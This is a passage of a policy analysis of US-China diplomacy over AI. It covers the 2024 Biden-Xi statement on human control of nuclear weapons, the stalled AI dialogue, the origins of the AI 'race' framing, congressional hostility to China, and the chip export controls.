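The nuclear statement took much longer. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). The official Chinese summary included a similar point, according to Dawn. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

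The wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is narrower than many summaries of it. Both armed forces remain free to use AI for early warning, intelligence analysis or planning strikes. Biden and Xi added that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but they did not rule out any particular system. China had earlier declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than 50 other governments supported, as China-US Focus reported in June 2024.

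Sullivan writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that negotiating the one sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year. The effort must therefore have begun by the autumn of 2023, before the Geneva meeting, which deserves less credit for the statement than some give it. Sullivan names two obstacles. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk on any subject, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so by agreeing to it Beijing would visibly differ from Moscow. Beijing may also have disliked appearing to follow an American lead. The United States had made the commitment on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China to match it, as RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) notes. Beijing agreed four months after suspending wider talks on nuclear arms control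 and eleven days after Trump's election.

No inspector has checked whether either side is keeping its word, and neither side asked for one. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that this is because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did. They conclude that the negotiations concerned only the timing and setting of the announcement. If Beijing secretly let a machine decide when to launch, Americans would be in greater danger from a Chinese malfunction, but handing their own decision to a machine would only add a second danger. Restraint is therefore the better choice for each side regardless of what it expects from the other, which makes the position easier than a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Sullivan said at the time that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons, and called the principle "a good place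 to start", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

A government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may want retaliation to be automatic, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that purpose. For such a government, promising human control would involve some sacrifice, and it might want proof that its rival was making the same one. But proof would have required letting foreigners inspect the most secret software in either country's arsenal, and demanding it would almost certainly have ended the negotiation.

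Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the statement the most significant product of the bilateral talks and their overall results modest. The statement shows that Beijing and Washington could agree on wording about a military use of AI. It is poor evidence that they could have limited the training of frontier models, because a government that keeps its promise while the other cheats may fall behind.

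### Why no second round followed

In August 2024 Sullivan spent two days with Wang Yi near Beijing. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to China's Foreign Ministry in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) lists AI safety among the subjects discussed but does not mention a second round. Neither government announced a date.

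The American election is the most likely reason for the delay that autumn. Biden had abandoned his campaign in July, and GZERO Media's *Sullivan trip sets up Biden-Xi call* reported that Beijing seemed to be waiting to see who would replace him. Washington was also building a separate forum for its partners, an international network of AI safety institutes. It hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November and did not invite China. Before Geneva, officials had already called the talks with Beijing "fundamentally different" from their work with like-minded countries.

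From January 2025, the reluctance came mainly from the United States. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they were uninterested and had a "far more laissez-faire" view of the technology. Gewirtz recalls that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, and he told ChinaTalk that the United States "didn't even want" the talks. Both men served in the previous administration and have an interest in blaming its successor, but the Chinese writer at Geopolitechs also describes the Trump White House as cold towards the dialogue. For most of the following year, the two governments' negotiations about AI concerned chips and computing power.

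Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva session and the next one, although the interruption is usually put at two years. The next session took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The gap between presidential talks was shorter, about eighteen months from Lima to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026.

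A new model, Claude Mythos, ended it. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that the model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release it to the public. Bessent, alarmed by what such a model could do to American banks, began to press for government reviews of new models. By 24 April a Treasury official was telling reporters that AI would be on the agenda in Beijing. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue.

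### Implications for the foreclosure argument

The strong version of the foreclosure argument is wrong about shared statements, since Biden and Xi agreed on the Lima statement two years after the chip controls began. Lost time matters more for the weak version. Gewirtz's account suggests that competition over AI helped to delay Chinese consent before Woodside, but it does not show how long the delay was.

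The longer delay, from January 2025, is harder to interpret. Just before Trump left for Beijing, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. That is close to what the foreclosure argument predicts. Yet Trump agreed to talks within days, while his administration still described AI as a race. Officials' estimate of the danger had changed since the winter. The race framing seems to have kept talks off the agenda while the risks looked remote, but to have had much less effect once a real model frightened the Treasury. A critic could answer that officials had dismissed the risks for so long because they were thinking only about winning. Gewirtz's recollections give this some support, since he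 describes the mockery of safety and the determination to win as parts of the same attitude.

There is little evidence that race framing destroyed an agreement that was ready to sign. The Americans had ruled out a joint statement before they reached Geneva, so there was no draft to abandon. The closest thing to a lost agreement is what Singer calls "chips for safety", in which Washington would have eased its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would have promised stronger safety measures. He writes that it was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. If China would have made serious commitments in return for chips, the obstacle was Washington's refusal to trade, and the argument that race framing foreclosed cooperation depends on why Washington refused. But neither government has published any terms, and a delegation that considered runaway AI a theoretical problem may not have had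 much to offer.

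## Who spread the race framing, and how far researchers were responsible

Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, was also one of the main designers of the chip controls that the delegation would not negotiate over. He had argued for such controls at a think tank before joining the White House. His career supports the critics' first premise, that security-oriented researchers supplied the narrative of a Chinese AI threat. But it is better evidence about the origin of the chip controls than of the narrative, because company heads were warning officials about Chinese AI before his think tank opened in 2019.

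### Early warnings, 2017–2019

Transformer reports that fear of losing an AI race spread in American technology and defence circles after China published its AI plan in July 2017. Researchers helped spread this fear early on. The Center for Strategic and International Studies worked with the defence contractor Booz Allen on a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the contest as at least as consequential as the space race.

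In the same year, seven years before Aschenbrenner's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer takes this from The New Yorker, which also reported that one official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg made a more modest argument when the Senate questioned him about a scandal over Facebook users' data. He said that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition.

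By mid-2019 the idea had reached presidential politics. Pete Buttigieg warned in the first Democratic debate that China could soon "run circles around us" in AI. The Intercept criticized this remark that summer, along with similar ones by the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank. The critics' first premise is therefore weak for the general idea of an AI race. Company heads voiced that idea at least as early as the researchers did, and they were better known.

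### From the think tanks to the White House

The researchers' influence is much easier to see from 2021. That March, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, delivered a final report of about 750 pages. The commission was not purely a researchers' body. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Transformer describes it as stacked with industry insiders. The report said that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. It also called for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to The Debrief's *U.S. Unprepared For Coming AI Threat, National Security Commission Finds*.

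Policymakers in Washington needed little persuading, because concern about China was already widespread in both parties, as an article reposted by the consulting firm WestExec noted at the time. The Commission's vice-chair, Robert Work, spoke of a "powerful bipartisan consensus" to win the technology competition. The Commission's contribution was a detailed programme.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, was working on similar proposals. Its founding head, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford and also sat on the Commission. In September 2020 he urged a congressional committee to support multilateral export controls on chip-making equipment. Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote CSET reports that called on the United States and its allies to do more to control the flow of chips and equipment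 to China.

By the end of 2021 all four were working for Biden, as was Chris McGuire, who had led research at the Commission. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, describes how they turned their proposals into the rules of October 2022. According to Transformer's summary, WIRED also traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. The same people wrote the proposals and then the rules, which is unusually strong evidence that research influenced policy.

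But they had instructions to start work on controls for chip-making equipment as early as the presidential transition, so Biden's team already wanted such a policy when it recruited them. McGuire told The Wire China that the first Trump administration's measures against the Chinese company Huawei had "demonstrated we had the regulatory tools". Biden asked for narrow chip controls, but told his staff to "go for the jugular" on technological competition with China more broadly. If CSET had never existed, the administration would probably still have restricted some equipment. It is less clear that it would also have cut off AI chips, because that extension of the plan depended on knowing how much computing power mattered to AI.

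Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, funded CSET and RAND, a large research organization that Matheny later led. It also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation's main interest in AI was the risk of global catastrophe, and its grants helped people with that concern reach government. Transformer cites no evidence that the foundation asked anyone to promote a race with China.

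### Why belief in AGI favours slowing China

Chip controls cost American companies sales, make allies resent the pressure to join in, and give China a reason to build its own industry. Whether a delay of a few years is worth this depends on what one expects to happen in those years.

Transformer identifies three ideas that became popular in Washington's policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together, these ideas make delaying China look extremely valuable. If AGI is close, even a short delay may last until it arrives. If progress then accelerates sharply, a small lead can become enormous before the follower can copy it, and if the leader's dominance is permanent, the follower never gets another chance. Chips were the one essential input that the United States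 and its allies could withhold. Someone who expects slow progress will draw the opposite conclusion, because withholding chips would delay China only temporarily but leave it with a new chip industry of its own.

Sullivan, who backed the controls in office, has since described the choice in much the same way. In January 2026, he and Tal Feldman wrote in Foreign Affairs that many decisions about chips depend on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or levels off. If it accelerates, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* its chip controls.

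It is harder to say how much this reasoning contributed to the original rules, which came out a month before ChatGPT. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that in 2021–2022 a general worry about misuse of advanced AI became a worry that China would misuse it or reach AGI first. The Biden administration publicly justified the rules on military grounds. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* defends them on the same grounds, arguing that earlier rules against sales to the Chinese military had failed because resellers inside China passed the chips on. That argument does not depend on AGI being developed. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that the military rationale was "a nice lie" and that the real aim was economic competition.

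Officials probably supported the same rule for different reasons. If so, the people who believed in AGI mattered most for designing the rule, since others supported it for reasons that did not depend on their forecast.

### Two essays from 2024

The best-known public statements of the AGI argument came too late to influence the October 2022 rules or the Geneva talks. Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace" in October 2024.

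Aschenbrenner makes his case about China in a chapter called *The Free World Must Prevail*. His example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

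He calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also realize that a lag of a few months could become permanent, so each side would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to cheat too. He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions of the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of weapons, so neither had much to gain from secretly building more. In his account, the United States would offer China a deal only once it was clearly going to win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety norms and limits on the technology's spread.

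In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", a term he took from a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly, use it to gain military superiority, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition in return for the same benefits. Transformer summarizes this as an offer to authoritarian countries that converted to liberal democracy. That overstates Amodei's condition. He required adversaries to stop competing, and hoped that democracy would spread afterwards.

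Both men were therefore willing to bargain with China, but only after it had effectively lost the race. Beijing could hardly see such terms as mutual restraint. Yet both plans concern who builds the most powerful systems, and neither essay contains an argument against regular talks or an incident channel. An American official could have agreed with either essay and still supported another meeting like the one in Geneva.

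Researchers who worried about AI catastrophe disagreed about this strategy. The physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent campaigner on AI risk, argued that it was fundamentally flawed and against US security interests. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he wrote that it was gaining support among AI safety and national security specialists, some of whom privately called it "crush China". There is some sign that official bodies were thinking along similar lines. In late 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI and wanted the Pentagon to give AI its "DX" rating, which would put the project ahead of other orders. But that does not show that the commissioners got the idea from either essay.

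### Contracts and campaigns against regulation

Companies had more immediate reasons to talk about China. Alex Karp, the head of the data company Palantir, said that either America or its adversaries China and Russia would own AI. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies wanted the Pentagon to spend more, and its budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion in this period and that Scale AI won one worth $249 million. These contracts help explain why the companies talked about China, but they are weaker evidence that such talk led to the sales, because the armed forces might have bought the products anyway.

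Other companies used China as an argument against regulation. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, so the warning about China may not have been decisive. The following year, OpenAI's proposals to the White House for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of requests ranging from faster construction of data centres to looser copyright rules for training data. The AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) argues more generally that talk of a race to AGI serves to justify regulatory inaction.

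The race framing could also support opposite policies, so an official who accepted it still had to decide how America should win. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would not overtake the United States, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world. Each company's position suited its business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to supply them.

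Much of this material comes from a 2026 preprint by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and Liu, the journalist who wrote the companion article in Transformer. They find that from 2017 onwards the technology industry used the China narrative to promote export controls, military partnerships and weaker regulation. The companion article draws on testimony, advertisements, lobbying documents, contracts and the careers of officials. Their method can establish who used the framing and who stood to gain, but not how often officials acted because of it. That would require a comparison with similar requests that did not mention China.

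Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funded CSET and RAND, is the main funder of Transformer, which Hashim edits, and also supports the centre where Liu works, as the article discloses. Readers might suspect Hashim and Liu of shifting blame from the foundation's grantees to Silicon Valley, and the headline does blame Silicon Valley. But the article also names the foundation, its grants and its links to Anthropic, which the foundation might find awkward.

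### The framing after the researchers lost influence

The second Trump administration kept the race language but removed much of the staff who had designed the earlier policy. In April 2025 Trump fired David Feith, who held Chhabra's old post at the National Security Council, and the administration later closed the whole technology directorate. In July it closed the State Department's office for emerging technology. The leaders of the American delegation in Geneva had come from those two offices. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

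Several of the new advisers came from the industry and doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, formerly of Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a change from guarding America's advantage in chips to exploiting it through exports. The fear of China remained. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported the prevailing theory that China stole American secrets and manipulated its own markets, and that American economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage in AI.

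This suggests that by 2025 the race framing no longer depended on the researchers. They may still be responsible for its earlier spread, since the framing could outlast their influence. The export policy in Trump's AI Action Plan also looked much like Biden's on paper. Still, company heads and politicians now had their own reasons to keep talking about a race, and AGI forecasts were not among the main ones.

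The researchers therefore bear a large share of the responsibility for the chip controls, and some for the belief that a lead in AI could become permanent. They are much less responsible for the general idea of a race, which companies were using before CSET existed. If the race framing helped keep talks off the agenda in 2025, officials were the most directly responsible, and several of them rejected the researchers' main forecast.

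### How the researchers defend their reading of China

People who hold the AGI view deny inventing a Chinese threat. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writes that he has no animus towards China and names it because it combines AI capabilities second only to America's, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state that it has already used against the Uyghurs. He also lists democratic governments and AI companies like his own among those who might use AI to seize power. Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI will bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender to a strategic competitor.

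Critics of Aschenbrenner's argument cite Chinese documents as evidence that China is not racing to build AGI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and the five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. These documents weaken his argument less than they seem to, because he was predicting a race that he accepted China had not properly begun. He wrote that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and he warned about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI".

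The two sides therefore disagree more about whether AI can give anyone lasting dominance than about China's present policy. If it can, a government with China's record and resources is dangerous whatever its current plans are. Otherwise, those plans are a good guide to what China will do, and the case for slowing its progress is much weaker.

Amodei says he is sceptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks there is some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

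## Hostility to China in Washington before the AI race framing

The rival explanation is that American politics had already ruled out agreements with China, so the race framing did not prevent cooperation. An American official who proposed working with Beijing would have faced a hostile Congress even if no researcher had written about Chinese AI.

American fear of losing an AI race took hold only after China published its AI plan in July 2017. Measures taken after that support the rival explanation only if American politicians had reasons for them other than this fear.

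### From the Wolf Amendment to the select committee

The clearest case came in April 2011, six years before the fear of an AI race, when Congress barred NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". The rule is named after Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the subcommittee that funded the science office. According to Federal Times' *NASA's budget prohibits work with, visitors from China* (2011), NASA suspended its one active agreement with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on movements inside the Earth, and its working groups with China's space agency stopped meeting. Congress has kept the ban since. SpaceNews reported that Bill Nelson, Biden's NASA administrator, told a House subcommittee in April 2023 that he wanted to keep it and warned of a "space race" with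 China.

The White House moved more slowly. According to the USC U.S.-China Institute, which has collected the China passages from successive national security strategies, early administrations were eager to bring China into the world economy, and by 2015 the passages included complaints about Chinese cyber-theft. In the strategy of December 2017, the first Trump administration called China a "revisionist power" that sought to "displace the United States in the Indo-Pacific region", as quoted in World Politics Review's *Trump's National Security Strategy Ratchets Up U.S. Competition With China*. The strategy came five months after China's AI plan, but AI was only a small part of it.

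Trump's first tariffs aimed specifically at China took effect in July 2018. His administration justified them by citing the theft of American technology and the pressure on American companies to hand it over. In May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, after prosecutors had accused the company of evading sanctions on Iran. The official case for each measure did not depend on AI, though AI may have had some relevance, since both disputes were partly about who would lead in advanced technology.

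The best evidence from after 2017 is a House of Representatives debate on 10 January 2023, six weeks after the release of ChatGPT, about whether to create a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The House voted 365 to 65 in favour, with Republicans unanimous and Democrats split 146 to 65, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 10, 2023* (2023). No speaker mentions artificial intelligence in the transcript, published in the Congressional Record as *Select Committee on the Strategic Competition* (2023). Members complained about Covid, stolen intellectual property, dependence on Chinese medicines, fentanyl, purchases of American farmland, threats to Taiwan and the persecution of the Uyghurs. Speaker Kevin McCarthy said that "the era of trusting Communist China is over" and traced the idea for the committee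 to a trip to Normandy in 2019.

The 65 members who voted against the committee did not necessarily want friendlier relations with China. Democrats who spoke against it feared that it would encourage hatred of Asian Americans, or thought that existing committees could do the work. One of them, Mark Takano, spoke of "intensifying great power competition". McCarthy also said that one of his greatest worries was that America would "fall behind Communist China", so politicians could use the language of a race without thinking about AI. On the same day Michael McCaul, the new chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made as plain a securitizing move as any in Aschenbrenner's essay when he called the Chinese Communist Party "an existential threat to our nation".

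### What the public thought

American opinion of China also became more negative before AI was a public issue. The table shows selected years from two decades of Pew Research Center polling, reported in *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026). Pew moved from telephone interviews to an online panel in 2020, and people gave harsher answers online, so the telephone and online figures are not directly comparable.

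| Survey | Method | Favourable to China | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2005 | Telephone | 43% | 35% |
| Spring 2011 | Telephone | 52% | 36% |
| Spring 2013 | Telephone | 36% | 51% |
| Spring 2017 | Telephone | 43% | 47% |
| Spring 2018 | Telephone | 38% | 48% |
| Spring 2019 | Telephone | 26% | 60% |
| March 2020 | Telephone | 27% | 66% |
| March 2020 | Online | 19% | 79% |
| Spring 2023 | Online | 14% | 83% |
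| Spring 2024 | Online | 16% | 81% |
| Spring 2025 | Online | 21% | 77% |
| March 2026 | Online | 27% | 71% |

The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose by 15 percentage points between 2011 and 2013. It rose by only one point between the spring of 2017 and the spring of 2018, when fear of an AI race took hold in Washington, and then by 12 points over the following year, when the trade war began. By early 2021, shortly before the National Security Commission on AI delivered its report, it had reached 77 per cent.

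Americans have become less hostile to China since 2023. According to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 15 per cent called China an enemy in a 2012 telephone poll. In online polls, the share reached 42 per cent in 2024, then fell to 28 per cent by January 2026. Talk of an AI race was loudest in those two years. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in July 2025 that a majority of Americans favoured cooperation and engagement with China, mainly because Democrats and independents had changed their minds.

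These figures count against the idea that the race framing worked by turning voters against China. But most critics of the framing argue that it persuaded officials, and none of the poll questions asked about AI. The figures also count against the idea that public hostility has made agreement permanently impossible, since that hostility is now well below its peak.

### How hostility constrains an agreement

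Congress can make diplomacy difficult even where it cannot forbid it. In May 2011, weeks after the Wolf Amendment became law, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, met China's science minister anyway. Holdren's office was responsible for carrying out a 1979 US–China science agreement, which was hard to do without talking to Chinese officials. The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) concluded that Congress cannot use its control of funding to stop the president from conducting diplomacy through the officials of his choice. Congress's auditors disagreed, and GAO's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) found that the office had broken the law by taking part in two dialogues with China.

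Holdren had to defend the meetings at a House hearing that November, Physics Today reported. House appropriators had proposed giving his office $3 million, less than half of what it had requested, according to *House Appropriators Chastise, Cut OSTP Because of China Dealings*. The talks had gone ahead and the administration had a respectable legal argument for them, but the head of any small agency could see that meeting with Chinese officials might put the agency's funding at risk.

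The ban has since gained an exception, set out in the text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). To use it, the science office or NASA must consult the FBI and notify Congress at least 30 days beforehand. It must also certify that the activity carries no risk of passing sensitive technology to China and will not involve knowing contact with officials whom the United States has found directly involved in human rights abuses. These requirements would seriously hinder a quick call about an AI accident if the science office had to make it. But the ban does not apply to the National Security Council, the State Department or the Treasury, which have led the American side in AI talks. It also does not cover work with several countries at once. Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* states that researchers with NASA money may not publish with Chinese co-authors alone,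 but that a paper with authors from a third country is generally acceptable.

The Senate matters mainly for verified limits. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, whereas a president can open talks, issue a statement or set up an incident channel without any vote. Binding limits on what American companies may build would probably need a treaty or new legislation. A president could promise such limits on his own authority, but his successor could drop them, as Trump dropped the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, so Beijing would have reason to give the promise less weight. Still, the Senate can approve a treaty with a rival, as it did in 1988, when it backed the missile treaty with the Soviet Union by 93 votes to 5.

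Members of Congress can use hearings and investigations to punish contacts with China long after they take place. The House Select Committee on China cannot pass legislation, but it can investigate and publicize what it finds. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, its chairman released a report on hundreds of NASA-supported publications that might have broken the Wolf Amendment, according to the committee's *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026).

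The electoral damage from seeming soft on China is harder to measure and probably uneven. Silver and Clancy report that 55 per cent of Republicans aged 50 and over call China an enemy, against 32 per cent of younger Republicans and 14 per cent of Democrats. A Republican who depends on older voters in a primary therefore has the most to fear. However, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (Montanaro 2026), written for NPR, reports a poll in which Americans largely saw China as an economic rival seeking global dominance but also wanted strong trade with it and lower tariffs.

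### Agreements reached in the same climate

Hostility did not rule out every agreement. In November 2023, months after the House vote, Biden and Xi met at Woodside and agreed to hold talks on AI. They also restored high-level contacts between the two armed forces, most of which Beijing had cut off in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In addition, they resumed cooperation against the drug trade and set up a working group on it.

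The drugs agreement is the more useful comparison because Washington made a concession to get it. The Commerce Department lifted the trade restrictions it had imposed in 2020 on a forensic institute run by the Chinese police over abuses against the Uyghurs. Ten months before it lifted them, members of the House had cited both those abuses and the Chinese chemicals used to make fentanyl as reasons to confront Beijing. The complaint about fentanyl became a reason to negotiate because American voters were dying of the drug and the Chinese police could do something about it.

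In 2023, Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the select committee, and other Republicans urged the State Department to let the 1979 science agreement lapse. After two short extensions, it expired in August 2024. The two governments renewed it for five years that December, after the presidential election. The new version covers only basic research and excludes critical and emerging technologies, including AI. It also adds protections for researchers and rules on sharing data.

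All of these agreements avoided a Senate vote, and each gave the administration a benefit it could defend at home: fewer dangerous encounters at sea, fewer overdoses or access to Chinese data. An AI dialogue or an incident channel could have met the same conditions, so American hostility alone cannot explain why the Geneva talks had no successor for 28 months. Judging by the science agreement, hostility usually seems to delay agreements and narrow their text. In the weak version of the foreclosure argument, the race framing has roughly the same effect.

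### The attacks on Bernie Sanders

Conservatives began attacking Sanders over the panel before either of the two Chinese scientists had spoken. The panel took place at the Capitol on 29 April 2026. It lasted about 75 minutes, and the scientists joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). They were Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs an expert committee on AI governance backed by China's science ministry, and Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

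The attacks seem to have drawn partly on a broader hostility to China. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's worries about AI but that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. He would presumably have said the same about a panel on vaccines or satellites. Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, combined an old grievance, Tsinghua's ties to the Communist Party, with a new one, that Beijing had just blocked Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. He complained that Sanders was offering a seat at the table to a country that was shutting American companies out. A conservative commentator called Sanders a communist.

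Sanders was also unusually easy to attack, because a month earlier he had proposed a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. Even the Democratic senator Mark Warner called the idea "idiocy" because it would give China an edge. It is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the guests and how much was about the bill.

According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, scientists from the two countries could sit down together. Defiance carried little political risk for him, since he had won a new six-year term in 2024. A senator facing a close race in November 2026 might have declined to hold the panel.

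### Whether AI gave the hostility a new subject

Critics of the race framing can accept nearly all of this history but argue that general hostility to China did not determine how officials would treat AI. Officials could have treated its dangers as a shared problem that required Chinese help, as they did with fentanyl, or treated the whole technology as something to keep out of Chinese hands, as they did with Huawei's. On this view, they had not yet chosen when AI arrived, and the race framing led them to choose the second approach. Members' silence about AI in the House debate supports this argument, since it suggests that as late as January 2023 most of them had no fixed view of AI as a Chinese threat. By May 2025, senators of both parties were talking about beating China at AI.

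The reply is persuasive about Congress, but less so about the executive branch, which had imposed the chip controls three months before that debate. It also has to account for space and telecoms, which Washington came to guard from China without anyone having to argue that superintelligence was near. The 2024 science agreement excluded quantum computing along with AI, although far fewer people had warned that a lead in quantum computing would bring permanent dominance. Washington was likely to guard a powerful technology with military uses from China whatever researchers wrote about it.

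Samm Sacks told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". She was criticizing the race framing, but her remark also implies that companies and researchers were drawing on existing hostility to China. They added a reason to think that AI mattered more than telecoms or space, and that a lost lead could never be recovered.

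## Export controls or rhetoric as the cause of Chinese reluctance

Chinese officials have complained mostly about American trade restrictions rather than hostile rhetoric. This suggests that the chip restrictions, not speeches about a race, made Beijing reluctant to cooperate. That would count against the foreclosure argument only if Washington would have restricted the chips even without the race framing.

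The question mainly concerns 2023 and 2024, when Beijing was slow to accept talks and then used the Geneva meeting to protest. In 2025 the Trump administration had little interest in talks, so nothing tested whether Beijing was still reluctant.

### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad restrictions on AI chips on 7 October 2022. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that the rules covered chips that could both perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and send data to other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Connection speed matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle. Nvidia's A100 and H100 passed both thresholds. The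 Bureau applied a "presumption of denial" to Chinese buyers, meaning it would normally refuse a licence.

The rules also covered the machines that make advanced chips and parts for Chinese supercomputers. Americans needed a licence to help China's most advanced chip factories. The rules applied even to chips that foreign companies made with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan could not simply supply China instead.

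### Four years of changes

The table's entries for the first three years come from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and most of the later entries come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Date | US decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 for China |
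| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and blacklists 140 more companies and institutions | Beijing opens an antitrust investigation into Nvidia |
| April–August 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, then grants it in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Chinese regulators question the chip's security |
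| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case | Beijing restricts imports |
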